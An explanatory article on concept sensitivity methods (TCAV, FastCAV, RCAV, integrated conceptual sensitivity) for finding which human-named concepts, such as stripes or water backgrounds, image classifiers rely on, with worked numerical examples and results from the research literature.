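# Concept sensitivity: using learned concept directions to find what an image classifier relies on

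## What it means to ask which concepts a classifier relies on

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "zebra" or "waterbird", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted automatically during training. Nobody can tell from reading those numbers why a picture got its label. Concept sensitivity is a way to investigate this using concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "striped" or "water background". A researcher collects example images of a concept and uses them to find a direction that represents it in the values the network computes from an image. The researcher then measures how the classifier's output, or its training, responds to changes along that direction.

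The approach dates from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues posted in 2017 and published in 2018. Their leading example was how sensitive a prediction of "zebra" is to the presence of stripes. The name "concept sensitivity" now covers two quantities. Directional sensitivity, from Kim and colleagues, describes a classifier's output for one image. DISC sensitivity, which Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in *Discover and Cure* (2023), is based on the training loss and measures how much a concept's influence varies across clusters of training images.

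### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in total. The network passes these through a series of layers, each made up of units. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units' outputs are the layer's activations, which become the input to the next layer. Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that early layers tend to respond to edges and deeper ones to more complex patterns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research.

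A layer with *m* units produces *m* activations for each picture. We can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space with *m* axes, one per unit. Kim and colleagues write this point as *f_l(x)*, where *x* is the picture and *l* the layer. If pictures of striped things tend to land towards one side of the space and other pictures towards the opposite side, the direction from the other pictures to the striped ones is a candidate for the concept direction of "striped".

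For each class, the last layer computes a score called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the activations the layer receives. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, a waterbird logit of 2 and a landbird logit of 0 give an 88% probability of "waterbird" and 12% of "landbird".

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example just given, the loss is about 0.13 if the bird really is a waterbird and about 2.13 if it is a landbird. The training program then computes a gradient, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight rose slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of pictures, and repeats.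 One pass through all the training pictures is an epoch, and training often runs for dozens or hundreds of epochs. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), aims only to make the average loss over the training pictures as small as possible.

Once a classifier's weights are fixed, gradients give the rate at which a logit changes with each pixel, or with each activation in some layer. Heatmaps often use the pixel gradients, while directional sensitivity uses the activation gradients to compute the logit's derivative along the concept direction.

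### The background as a shortcut

Nothing in this procedure specifies which parts of the picture the network should use. To study the consequences, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built an image set called Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the landbirds appear on land and 95% of the waterbirds on water. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. The table lists the resulting groups as given in *Mind the GAP* (2024), a later paper on the same problem. The last column, added here, shows how a rule that used only the background would perform.

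| Group | Training images | Test images | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses that term for a correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. If the task were instead to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the spurious feature. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a trained model uses it to classify images.

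Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on these images in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set, but 60.0% on the group where it did worst.

The average is high because it weights each group by its share of the training set, to estimate accuracy on a test set drawn from the same source. Waterbirds on land are 56 of 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, so getting 40% of them wrong would lower the average by less than half a point. The rule that ignores the bird would score 95% under the same weighting, so the 97.3% alone is very little evidence that the network had learned anything about birds. Training accuracy would not have helped either, since it was 100% in every group. The network had enough capacity to fit the exceptions one by one without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

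Still, 60% is well above the 0% that a pure background rule would get on its worst group, so the bird must have affected the predictions too. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on a version of Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation. The same network reached 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They also found that the logits for a Waterbirds picture are roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the logits for the background alone. So for a waterbird in a forest, the bird shifts the prediction towards waterbird and the forest shifts it towards landbird, and sometimes the forest has the larger effect.

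These figures no longer represent the best achievable results. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 97% by carefully choosing the network and its earlier training, then retraining the last layer on images in which the correlation did not hold. That fix requires knowing what the spurious property is, or at least having images in which it does not match the label as usual. Outside purpose-built test sets, people often don't know what the spurious property is. Kirichenko and colleagues mention networks that learned to recognise pneumonia from hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays.

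*Navigating Shortcuts* partly explains why a classifier can learn to identify waterbirds by the background even when the bird is visible. The network receives only images and labels, and no definition of a waterbird, so it can learn any property that lowers the loss. Training also tends to favour features that are easier to learn. If the relevant feature is noisy, a spurious feature such as the background can be more reliable within the training data.

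### What a heatmap leaves open

The obvious way to find a shortcut is to use a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each region of the image by its importance for one prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the class logit with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the activations and gradients of a late layer and gives a coarser map.

This can work rather well on Waterbirds. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) applied Grad-CAM to a random selection of test images, and the maps for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 concentrated on the background. Anyone who saw a few of these maps would correctly suspect that the classifier relies on the background.

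But the map gives only a location, which can hold many properties at once. Wu and colleagues show a picture that a classifier wrongly labelled "cat", with a heatmap over the region responsible. The map doesn't show whether the error came from the region's whiteness, its wrinkled texture, or an object such as a pillow. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, make the same point with a correct prediction. Their map for a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, marks the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but doesn't show whether colour or shape was decisive. They add that such maps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the bird, so two species can get similar maps for quite different reasons.

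Each heatmap also covers only one picture. Kim and colleagues ask the reader to imagine two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", someone would have to go through the maps one at a time and form an impression. A user who is worried about a particular concept, such as "wrinkled fabric", also has no way to ask about it with a heatmap.

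These limits apply to methods that produce a single map per prediction. To address them, Achtibat and colleagues propose a separate heatmap for each internal channel of the network, along with example images that show what the channel responds to. A person must then work out what each channel represents. With concept sensitivity, the user instead starts by choosing a concept, which may be a colour, a texture, a part of an object or a whole object. The user defines it with a set of example images (Kim and colleagues used only 30 in some experiments) and then examines what the network does with it.

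### Encoded, sensitive, causal

Suppose someone suspects that a bird classifier relies on water. This can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Saying that a classifier relies on a concept, such as water, may mean that the concept is encoded, so that one can tell from only the activations at some layer whether the picture contained water. The standard test is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations and then tests on new pictures. According to Barez and colleagues, this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks. However, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) explain in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, the probe learns separately from the network. It may therefore pick up a correlation that the network never uses.

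A stronger claim is that the output is sensitive to the concept. To test this, we can add a small step along the concept direction to one picture's activations and run the rest of the network from there. If the "waterbird" logit rises, the output is sensitive to "water" for that picture. This tests what the network computes from its activations, so it gives more direct evidence than a probe that the network uses the concept.

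Most people care about the causal claim that replacing the water in the picture with forest, without changing the bird, changes the decision. Sensitivity does not guarantee this, because the logit may move too little to change the top class, and a step along the concept direction may lead to activations that no real picture would produce. Waterbirds makes the causal claim easy to check because its makers pasted in the backgrounds. With ordinary photographs, it is much harder to change only one property.

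Kirichenko and colleagues give a clear example of a concept that is encoded but has no causal effect on the decision. They used "Dominoes" images, each made of two small pictures, one above the other. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows one of two things that are harder to tell apart, such as a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress. The bottom half defines the correct label, but in one version of the training set the top half always matches it, so either half is enough to predict the label. When they tested the trained network on images in which the halves could disagree, its worst-group accuracy was 0%. The network used only the top half, and swapping the 7 for a 9 under the same digit did not change its answer.

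Then they trained a probe to identify the bottom half from the activations of the same network's final convolutional layer, using images in which matching and mismatched halves were equally common. The probe was highly accurate for both digits and clothes. For cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart, a perfect correlation in the network's training data prevented the probe from reading the bottom half accurately. So for digits and clothes, the information was still present near the end of the network, but the last layer gave it too little weight to affect the outcome. An auditor looking for a shortcut would be misled by such a probe, because finding "water" in a bird classifier's activations does not show that water affects its classifications.

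The reverse can also happen, at least within a given part of a network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into patches and keeps a set of activations for each. They had trained it to count black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy on test images. In the final layers, a probe on the patches containing objects could read the count with more than 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activations with ones from a picture with a different count left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, a probe on the object patches did poorly, but the same replacement could change the prediction.

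Huang and Chang studied one network on synthetic images, and they intervened on its activations rather than on the picture, so "causal" here refers to the effect of those activations. The number of shapes in the picture did determine the network's answer, since the network counted perfectly, but one copy of that information, late in the computation, had no effect. A concept can therefore matter to a decision even when the activations being examined play no part in it, so any claim about what a classifier relies on needs to specify the layer.

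## How a concept direction is learned from example images

A concept direction belongs to one layer of one network. To find the direction for "striped", Kim and colleagues start with a set of pictures of striped things and a set of comparison pictures, often picked at random. They run both sets through the network without changing its weights and record the activations at the chosen layer. Then they train a linear classifier on those activations to tell the two sets apart. This classifier divides the activation space with a flat boundary and labels each point by the side it falls on. The concept direction is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

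Suppose a layer had only two units. Two striped pictures produce activations of (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two comparison pictures produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). One direction that separates them is (0.6, 0.8). To find how far along this direction a picture lies, we take the dot product of its activations and the direction, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The first striped picture gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the second gets 9.2. The comparison pictures get 3.0 and 2.6, so any cut-off between 3.0 and 6.4 separates the two groups.

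Real layers are far larger. The final convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 activations at each position of a 7 by 7 grid over the image. Kim and colleagues flatten such a grid into a single list, which in this case has 100,352 numbers, so stripes in the top left corner affect different axes from stripes in the bottom right.

Each layer needs its own direction, and Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure at many layers. Wu and colleagues use only the activations that enter the last layer, because DISC sensitivity uses the gradient of that layer's weights. Their network is still training, so they have to relearn the directions as its weights change. They list the extra computation as one of the method's limitations.

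### Where the concept images come from

The quickest source of example images is a search engine. Kim and colleagues used one to collect 30 pictures of each concept when they studied the class "dumbbell". The pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes, so a user can ask about almost anything that is easy to photograph.

Labelled image sets take more work to build but give better control. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) takes its concepts from Broden, an image set that includes 48 patterns, such as "striped" and "polka-dotted", with 120 pictures of each. It also tests different numbers of pictures on three networks and recommends at least 60 per concept. That is twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for dumbbells, though the right number presumably depends on how much the concept varies in appearance.

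Both approaches suit someone who already has a concept in mind. DISC searches for unstable concepts, so it needs many candidates. Wu and colleagues built a concept bank of 224 concepts in six categories and used the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion to make 200 pictures of each, with the concept's name as the prompt. They chose which categories to use for each image set. They acknowledge that the generator may have biases. If it nearly always draws beds with curtains behind them, for example, the direction for "bed" will partly represent curtains.

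Some properties come in degrees, so sorting pictures into "has it" and "lacks it" loses information. An example from histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, is the average size of the cell nuclei. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller proposed regression concept vectors for this field in 2018. Each picture has activations *a* and a measured value *c*, and a linear regression finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that bring *w · a + b* closest to *c* across the pictures. The concept direction is *w* divided by its length, which in this example points towards larger nuclei. The method needs no comparison set.

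A concept direction can also be learned without concept images. Schmalwasser and colleagues mention two methods that do this, *Text2Concept* (2023) and *LG-CAV* (2024). Both start from a separate model trained on images and text together, which places a description close to the images it fits. A learned mapping between that model's space and the classifier's activation space then turns a phrase into a concept direction. This avoids the need to collect concept images, but the result depends on what the separate model associates with the phrase and on how accurate the mapping is.

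### What to compare the concept with

The comparison pictures influence the direction as much as the concept pictures do, because the direction points from the comparison set towards the concept set. The comparison pictures are usually random photographs, which are easy to collect and cover so many subjects that they have few properties in common. Each random set gives a somewhat different direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many sets.

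Random photographs can also differ from the concept pictures in ways unrelated to the concept. A close-up of striped cloth has no separate object, while most random photographs show one. A linear classifier that learned to detect "no object" would separate these sets well, and the direction for "dotted" would have the same flaw. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions that are far from perpendicular.

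To address this, they learn a relative direction by comparing a concept with related concepts. For "striped", the comparison set consists of dotted and meshed pictures. Features that all three textures share no longer help to separate the sets, so they should have little influence on the direction. They used relative directions in many of their experiments, including the one on zebras. The direction now represents "striped rather than dotted or meshed", so a picture that lies far along it may have no stripes but look even less like dots or mesh than like stripes.

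DISC's directions are also relative, but more loosely, because Wu and colleagues draw each concept's comparison pictures at random from the rest of the bank. All the pictures come from the same generator, so a generated look that they all share cannot separate the concept's pictures from the comparison pictures.

The comparison images can also be ones known to lack the concept, rather than random ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues tried this with chest X-rays whose written reports had ruled out the finding in question. To their surprise, the linear classifiers were less accurate than with random scans, whichever fitting method they used. They suspect a problem in how they sampled the data. Another possible reason is that radiologists tend to report ruling out a finding when the scan gives some reason to look for it, which would make these scans harder to tell from positive ones. In that case,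 the lower accuracy would not mean that the direction was worse.

The concept may also be more common in some classes than in others. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, used bird photographs labelled with attributes. If they compared all the birds that had an attribute with all those that lacked it, the direction could partly reflect which species were in each group. As an alternative, they computed the difference within each species and averaged the results, weighting each species equally. The two methods gave considerably different sensitivity results for some combinations of attribute and class.

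### Fitting the direction

When there are more axes than pictures, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups of pictures, even if the pictures were assigned at random. This is the case with 60 concept pictures, 60 comparison pictures and 100,352 axes. Infinitely many boundaries separate the two sets, and they have different perpendicular directions. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) illustrates this by rotating a concept direction in two and three dimensions, where the classification loss stays low over a fairly wide range of angles. Separating the examples therefore does not by itself determine the direction, which also depends on the fitting method.

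Let *aᵢ* be the activations for picture *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 for a concept picture and −1 for a comparison picture. A linear classifier computes *w · aᵢ + b* and predicts "concept" if the result is positive. Logistic regression chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢ*(*w · aᵢ + b*))).

This is the same kind of loss that image classifiers use, applied to two classes. A linear support vector machine (SVM) minimises

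λ‖*w*‖² + Σ max(0, 1 − *yᵢ*(*w · aᵢ + b*)).

The first term favours a wide margin. In it, ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w* and λ is a constant that the user sets. The second term is zero for any picture that is far enough on the correct side of the boundary. With either method, the concept direction is *v* = *w*/‖*w*‖.

An SVM's support vectors are the pictures that lie at the edge of the margin or inside it, and so determine the boundary. In the two-unit example, the SVM with the widest margin gives the direction (0.71, 0.71), and its support vectors are (4, 5), (1, 3) and (3, 1). Moving the remaining striped picture from (6, 7) to (16, 7) would not change the boundary or the direction.

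A simpler method uses every picture equally. We average the activations of the concept pictures to get *μ_C*, average those of the comparison pictures to get *μ_N*, and subtract:

*v* ∝ *μ_C* − *μ_N*.

The symbol ∝ means we then scale the result to length one. Papers call this direction the difference of means, the pattern direction or PatternCAV. In the two-unit example, the averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8).

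FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, instead subtracts the average over all the pictures, *μ_all*:

*v* ∝ *μ_C* − *μ_all*.

Schnoor and colleagues list this as a separate method from the difference of means, but the two give the same direction. With *n_C* concept pictures and *n_N* comparison pictures,

*μ_C* − *μ_all* = (*n_N* / (*n_C* + *n_N*)) × (*μ_C* − *μ_N*).

The fraction changes only the vector's length, and scaling the vector to length 1 removes that difference. In the example, *μ_all* is (3.5, 4). Subtracting it from (5, 6) leaves (1.5, 2), which again scales to (0.6, 0.8). FastCAV also sets the classifier's cut-off by placing the boundary through *μ_all*.

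Schmalwasser and colleagues explain when such a simple rule should work. Fisher's linear discriminant uses *v* ∝ *Σ*⁻¹(*μ_C* − *μ_N*), where the matrix *Σ* describes how activations vary together within each set. If both sets form round Gaussian clouds of the same size, *Σ* doesn't affect the direction, so *v* points along the difference of means. They connect this to the SVM using an earlier result that a linear SVM gives the same direction as Fisher's method applied to the support vectors alone. In large layers, most pictures are support vectors. In the ResNet-50 layer described above, 77% of the concept pictures and 98% of the random ones were.

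The FastCAV paper calls these assumptions strong and says they probably don't hold in practice. Still, estimating *Σ* gave worse results in most of the networks tested. On ResNet-50, Fisher's full method classified 72% of new pictures correctly, compared with 89% for FastCAV. This is probably because 120 pictures are far too few to estimate how 100,000 activations vary together.

### How FastCAV compares with the support vector machine

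Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the two methods on the Broden patterns, using eight networks trained to classify ordinary photographs. The table gives their results for the layer just before the classification. Times are in seconds per direction, and accuracies are for pictures not used in the fitting. Networks whose names start with ViT or EVA are vision transformers.

| Network | Activations | FastCAV time | SVM time | FastCAV accuracy | SVM accuracy |
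|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 131,072 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 95% | 95% |
| ResNet-50 | 100,352 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 98% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 196,608 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 96% | 98% |
| RegNetY | 1,064,448 | 6.1 | 312.4 | 97% | 98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 151,296 | 1.0 | 50.5 | 87% | 85% |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 328,960 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 94% | 92% |
| EVA-G/14 | 812,416 | 4.7 | 282.8 | 95% | 94% |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 1,049,600 | 6.1 | 252.2 | 93% | 95% |

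The reported speed-up from FastCAV is 46.4 times on average and 63.6 times at most, which fits these timings. In a smaller second run, the timings work out to factors between about 57 and 180, so the exact figure depends a good deal on the set-up. The saving matters when someone needs thousands of directions. Covering all the chosen layers of RegNetY with an SVM would have taken more than four days. FastCAV made it possible to relearn texture directions after every epoch of a ResNet-50's training.

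The two methods are similarly accurate overall. Across all layers and networks, FastCAV was more accurate for 43.6% of the directions and the SVM for 36.9%, with ties for the rest. Accuracy differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the directions, and FastCAV did better in most of these. But in one layer of ViT-B/16, the SVM reached 95% on a concept for which FastCAV reached only 55%, barely better than guessing. The FastCAV paper suggests that in such cases the two averages lie close together compared with how widely the pictures are spread. Each direction is therefore worth checking before use, whichever method produced it.

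Two methods can reach similar accuracy with different directions. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between FastCAV and the SVM, it averaged 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network, which corresponds to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. That is close for a space with so many axes, but the two directions could still respond differently to things other than the concept.

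Walker proposes another way to choose the direction, based on the region where two concepts meet. He finds pairs of activations, one from each concept, that mark the boundary between them. He then takes the unit vector from one activation to the other in each pair and looks for the vector most similar to these on average. He tested the method mainly on a small network that reads handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. In one test, he added the direction between digits 1 and 2 to the direction between 2 and 3 to see whether the sum resembled the direction between 1 and 3. Boundary-based directions passed this test more often than those from a linear classifier.

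But that is weak evidence that they represent the digits better. Before scaling, differences of means always pass the same test, because (*μ₂* − *μ₁*) + (*μ₃* − *μ₂*) equals *μ₃* − *μ₁* whatever the averages represent.

### Checking the direction

The basic check on a concept direction is held-out accuracy, the share of new concept and comparison pictures that the linear classifier labels correctly. Accuracy on the training pictures is uninformative, because a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of pictures in a large layer. Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set. Guessing gives 50% accuracy if the two kinds of picture are equally common. Schnoor and colleagues warn that held-out accuracy is misleading when the sets are very unequal in size, because a classifier that always gives the more common label will score well.

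Held-out accuracy also shows where in the network a concept is easy to read. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy was high at every layer for colours, but rose in the deeper layers for objects and other more abstract concepts. They treat it as a lower bound on how well a layer has learned the concept. A low score may mean that the layer doesn't encode the concept, that a flat boundary can't separate it, or that the example pictures were poor.

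Even a high score does not establish which property the classifier picked up. To check, Kim and colleagues sort pictures not used in the fitting by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and the concept direction. They learned a direction for "CEO" from pictures in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the example pictures wore pinstriped suits or ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties by their similarity to a direction for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

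These are a few chosen examples, and a person has to judge what the top pictures have in common. But sorting takes little work, and it can reveal an unwanted property in the example set before anyone draws conclusions from the direction. If the user had wanted "CEO" to mean a role rather than a style of dress, the pinstripes would suggest a problem with the example set.

Kim and colleagues also start from a random image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to move its activations further along the concept direction. For "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky", they judged that the resulting patterns reflected the intended concept.

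These checks show only whether the chosen layer encodes the concept, because they ignore everything the network computes after that layer. To judge whether the network uses the concept, Schnoor and colleagues measure how sensitive its output is to the concept.

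## How sensitivity to a concept is computed

Directional sensitivity measures how fast a class logit changes as one picture's activations move along a concept direction. As before, *f_l(x)* stands for the activations of picture *x* at layer *l*, and the unit vector *v* is the concept direction. Let *h* be the part of the network after layer *l*, which turns those activations into the logit for one class. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity as

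*S(x)* = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*f_l(x)* + ε*v*) − *h*(*f_l(x)*)] / ε.

This is the change in the logit for a tiny step, divided by the length of the step. Nobody has to take the step, because calculus gives the same number as a dot product:

*S(x)* = ∇*h*(*f_l(x)*) · *v*.

One backward pass through the network computes ∇*h*, the logit's gradient with respect to the activations, and the same gradient then serves for every concept at that layer. (DISC sensitivity uses the gradient of the loss instead.)

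A positive sensitivity means that slightly more of the concept would raise the logit. It doesn't mean that the picture contains the concept.

To describe a whole class, Kim and colleagues count signs. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which *S(x)* is above zero:

TCAV score = (number of class pictures with *S(x)* > 0) / (number of class pictures).

Suppose a layer has two units with activations *a* and *b*, the logit is 2*a* + *b*², and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient is (2, 2*b*), so the sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2*b*, or 1.2 + 1.6*b*. For four pictures of the class, this gives:

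| Picture | Activations | Gradient | Directional sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | −0.4 |
| C | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| D | (2, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Their mean is 0.8.

### What counting signs discards

Picture D counts as much toward the TCAV score as picture A, although A is five times as sensitive. The problem gets worse when we compare concepts. Suppose the layer had a third unit, *c*, and the logit were 2*a* + *b*² + 0.01*c*. A concept whose direction lay along *c* would have a sensitivity of only 0.01 for every picture, but its TCAV score would be 1, higher than the 0.75 of a concept that matters far more.

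*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) explains that signs are used because nobody knows in advance what counts as a large sensitivity. If we made all the activations in a layer ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, the network would give the same answers, but every sensitivity at that layer would fall to a tenth of its value and keep its sign. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that takes size into account. The mean does so, but it hides that picture B responds in the opposite direction from the rest. Looking at all the sensitivities is safer than looking at either summary.

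Signs are least informative near the end of the network. If only a weighted sum separates a layer from the logit, the gradient is the same list of weights for every picture, so all the pictures have the same sensitivity and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. This applies even to the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, because the network only averages that layer's activations over the grid before taking the weighted sum. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found that their own sign-based score moved steadily towards its extremes in layers closer to the output. A score of 1 in a late layer can therefore come from a tiny effect, and a slightly different concept direction could change it to 0.

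### What Kim and colleagues found in 2018

Kim and colleagues applied the TCAV score to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used networks for classifying ordinary photographs. Many results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. This fitted an earlier observation that pictures generated to strongly activate a network's dumbbell unit showed an arm holding the weight.

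Other results suggested social biases in the training photographs. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The "apron" result means that moving an apron picture's activations towards "female" tended to raise the apron logit. By itself, it doesn't show that the network would fail to recognize an apron on a man.

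Sensitivity also depended on the layer. The signal for race grew stronger towards the output, while stripes affected the zebra logit in earlier layers. In one GoogLeNet layer, "dotted" also got a high score for zebras, but a significance test removed it.

In 2021, Schrouff and colleagues again found high scores for stripes in zebra classification, and got consistent results from GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNet-V2. For most of these findings, though, nobody knows independently whether the network uses the concept. Pfau and colleagues make this point about GoogLeNet, where it is still unknown whether the network uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

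Kim and colleagues also studied a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). At grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. At grade 1, aneurysms had a fairly high score even though doctors associate them with a higher grade, and the model often graded these mild cases as grade 2. After seeing this, the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on aneurysms at grade 1.

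The score is consistent with the error but doesn't fully explain it. It is computed from the grade 1 logit, so a positive sensitivity means that aneurysms raise that logit. To push a mild case up to grade 2, they would have to raise the grade 2 logit by more, which the grade 1 score doesn't measure.

### When a concept matters but the derivative is zero

A derivative describes only the effect of small changes to the current activations, so it can make a concept look unimportant in pictures where the logit depends heavily on it. This problem is called saturation. Suppose a network computes its zebra logit as 5 − max(0, 5 − *s*), where *s* is the amount of evidence for stripes. The logit rises with *s* up to 5 and then stays there. For a picture with *s* = 8, a small change in *s* doesn't affect the logit, so the directional sensitivity is zero and the picture doesn't count towards the TCAV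 score. But removing the stripes altogether would lower the logit from 5 to 0. A picture with weak stripe evidence, at *s* = 1, would have a sensitivity of 1.

Using probabilities instead of logits adds another region where the output barely changes. Suppose the waterbird logit is 6 points above the landbird logit, which gives a waterbird probability of 99.8%. Increasing that lead by one point would raise the probability by less than 0.2 percentage points. But if the water in the picture contributed 8 points to the lead, the probability without it would be 12%.

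Schrouff and colleagues point out that a high sensitivity is also ambiguous. It means that the gradient lines up with the concept direction, but moving in that direction might raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Taking a step of real size

The most direct remedy is to take a step that isn't tiny and see what happens. Pfau and colleagues do this in a method they call Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). With *p* for the class probability computed from the layer's activations and α for the length of the step, the sensitivity of one picture is

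*s(x)* = *p*(*f_l(x)* + α*v*) − *p*(*f_l(x)*).

For a class, RCAV takes the share of pictures where *s(x)* is zero or more and subtracts 0.5, so a concept with no consistent effect should score about 0.

The step can change the answer. Picture B in the worked example has a sensitivity of −0.4. A step of length 1 takes its activations from (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.2), and the logit rises from 3 to 3.24. All four logits rise with a step of this length, so the share of positive pictures goes from 0.75 to 1. (RCAV itself uses probabilities, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with logits.)

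Pfau and colleagues tested RCAV on images in which they could change a concept and measure the effect on the prediction. One set contained microscope images of lymph node tissue. The researchers raised the contrast of the cancerous samples, so that a network could use contrast as a shortcut, and trained Inception-v3 on these images. Then they changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction moved. Given two images, RCAV correctly identified the one whose prediction was more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time. TCAV's gradient-based sensitivity was right 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

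The other set consisted of small pictures of clothes with new textures, such as spirals on all the T-shirts and zigzags on all the shirts. On this set, the figures were 64% for RCAV and 53% for TCAV.

The 92% and 45% come from the layer where TCAV did worst. RCAV's lead was much smaller in the three other layers tested on the tissue images, where it got between 83% and 91% of the pairs right and TCAV got between 68% and 70%.

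It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the longer step. With a step of 0.1 instead of 10, RCAV still ordered 81% of the pairs correctly, and the average change in probability was a hundred times smaller, as we would expect if the probability changed almost linearly with the step. Another possible explanation is how Pfau and colleagues scored TCAV. They describe the score as a cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length. Two pictures whose gradients point the same way would get the same score, even if the classifier's output changed far more for one than for the other.

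They also ran negative controls on GoogLeNet, pairing concepts with classes that seemed unrelated to them, such as textures with "great white shark" and colours with "apron". TCAV gave a significant result in every test, while RCAV gave none after a correction for the number of tests. Much of this difference comes from RCAV's stricter significance test. When RCAV was combined with TCAV's original test, it gave false alarms in 93% of the shark tests. When both methods used the stricter test, without the correction, the rates were 13% for RCAV and 60% for TCAV, so RCAV's way of measuring sensitivity seems to help too. These rates assume that the pairs are unrelated, which nobody has confirmed.

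### Adding up the sensitivity along a path

A single step still leaves open how long the step should be. Schrouff and colleagues instead start from a baseline, such as the activations for a black image, and follow a straight path to the activations of the picture. Their method, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), adapts integrated gradients, an existing way to make heatmaps. With *a′* for the baseline's activations, and with *h* now giving the class probability, the formula is

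ICS(*x*) = [(*f_l(x)* − *a′*) · *v*] × ∫₀¹ ∇*h*(*a′* + *t*(*f_l(x)* − *a′*)) · *v* d*t*.

The integral is the average directional sensitivity along the path. The bracketed term in front of it is how much further the picture lies along the concept direction than the baseline.

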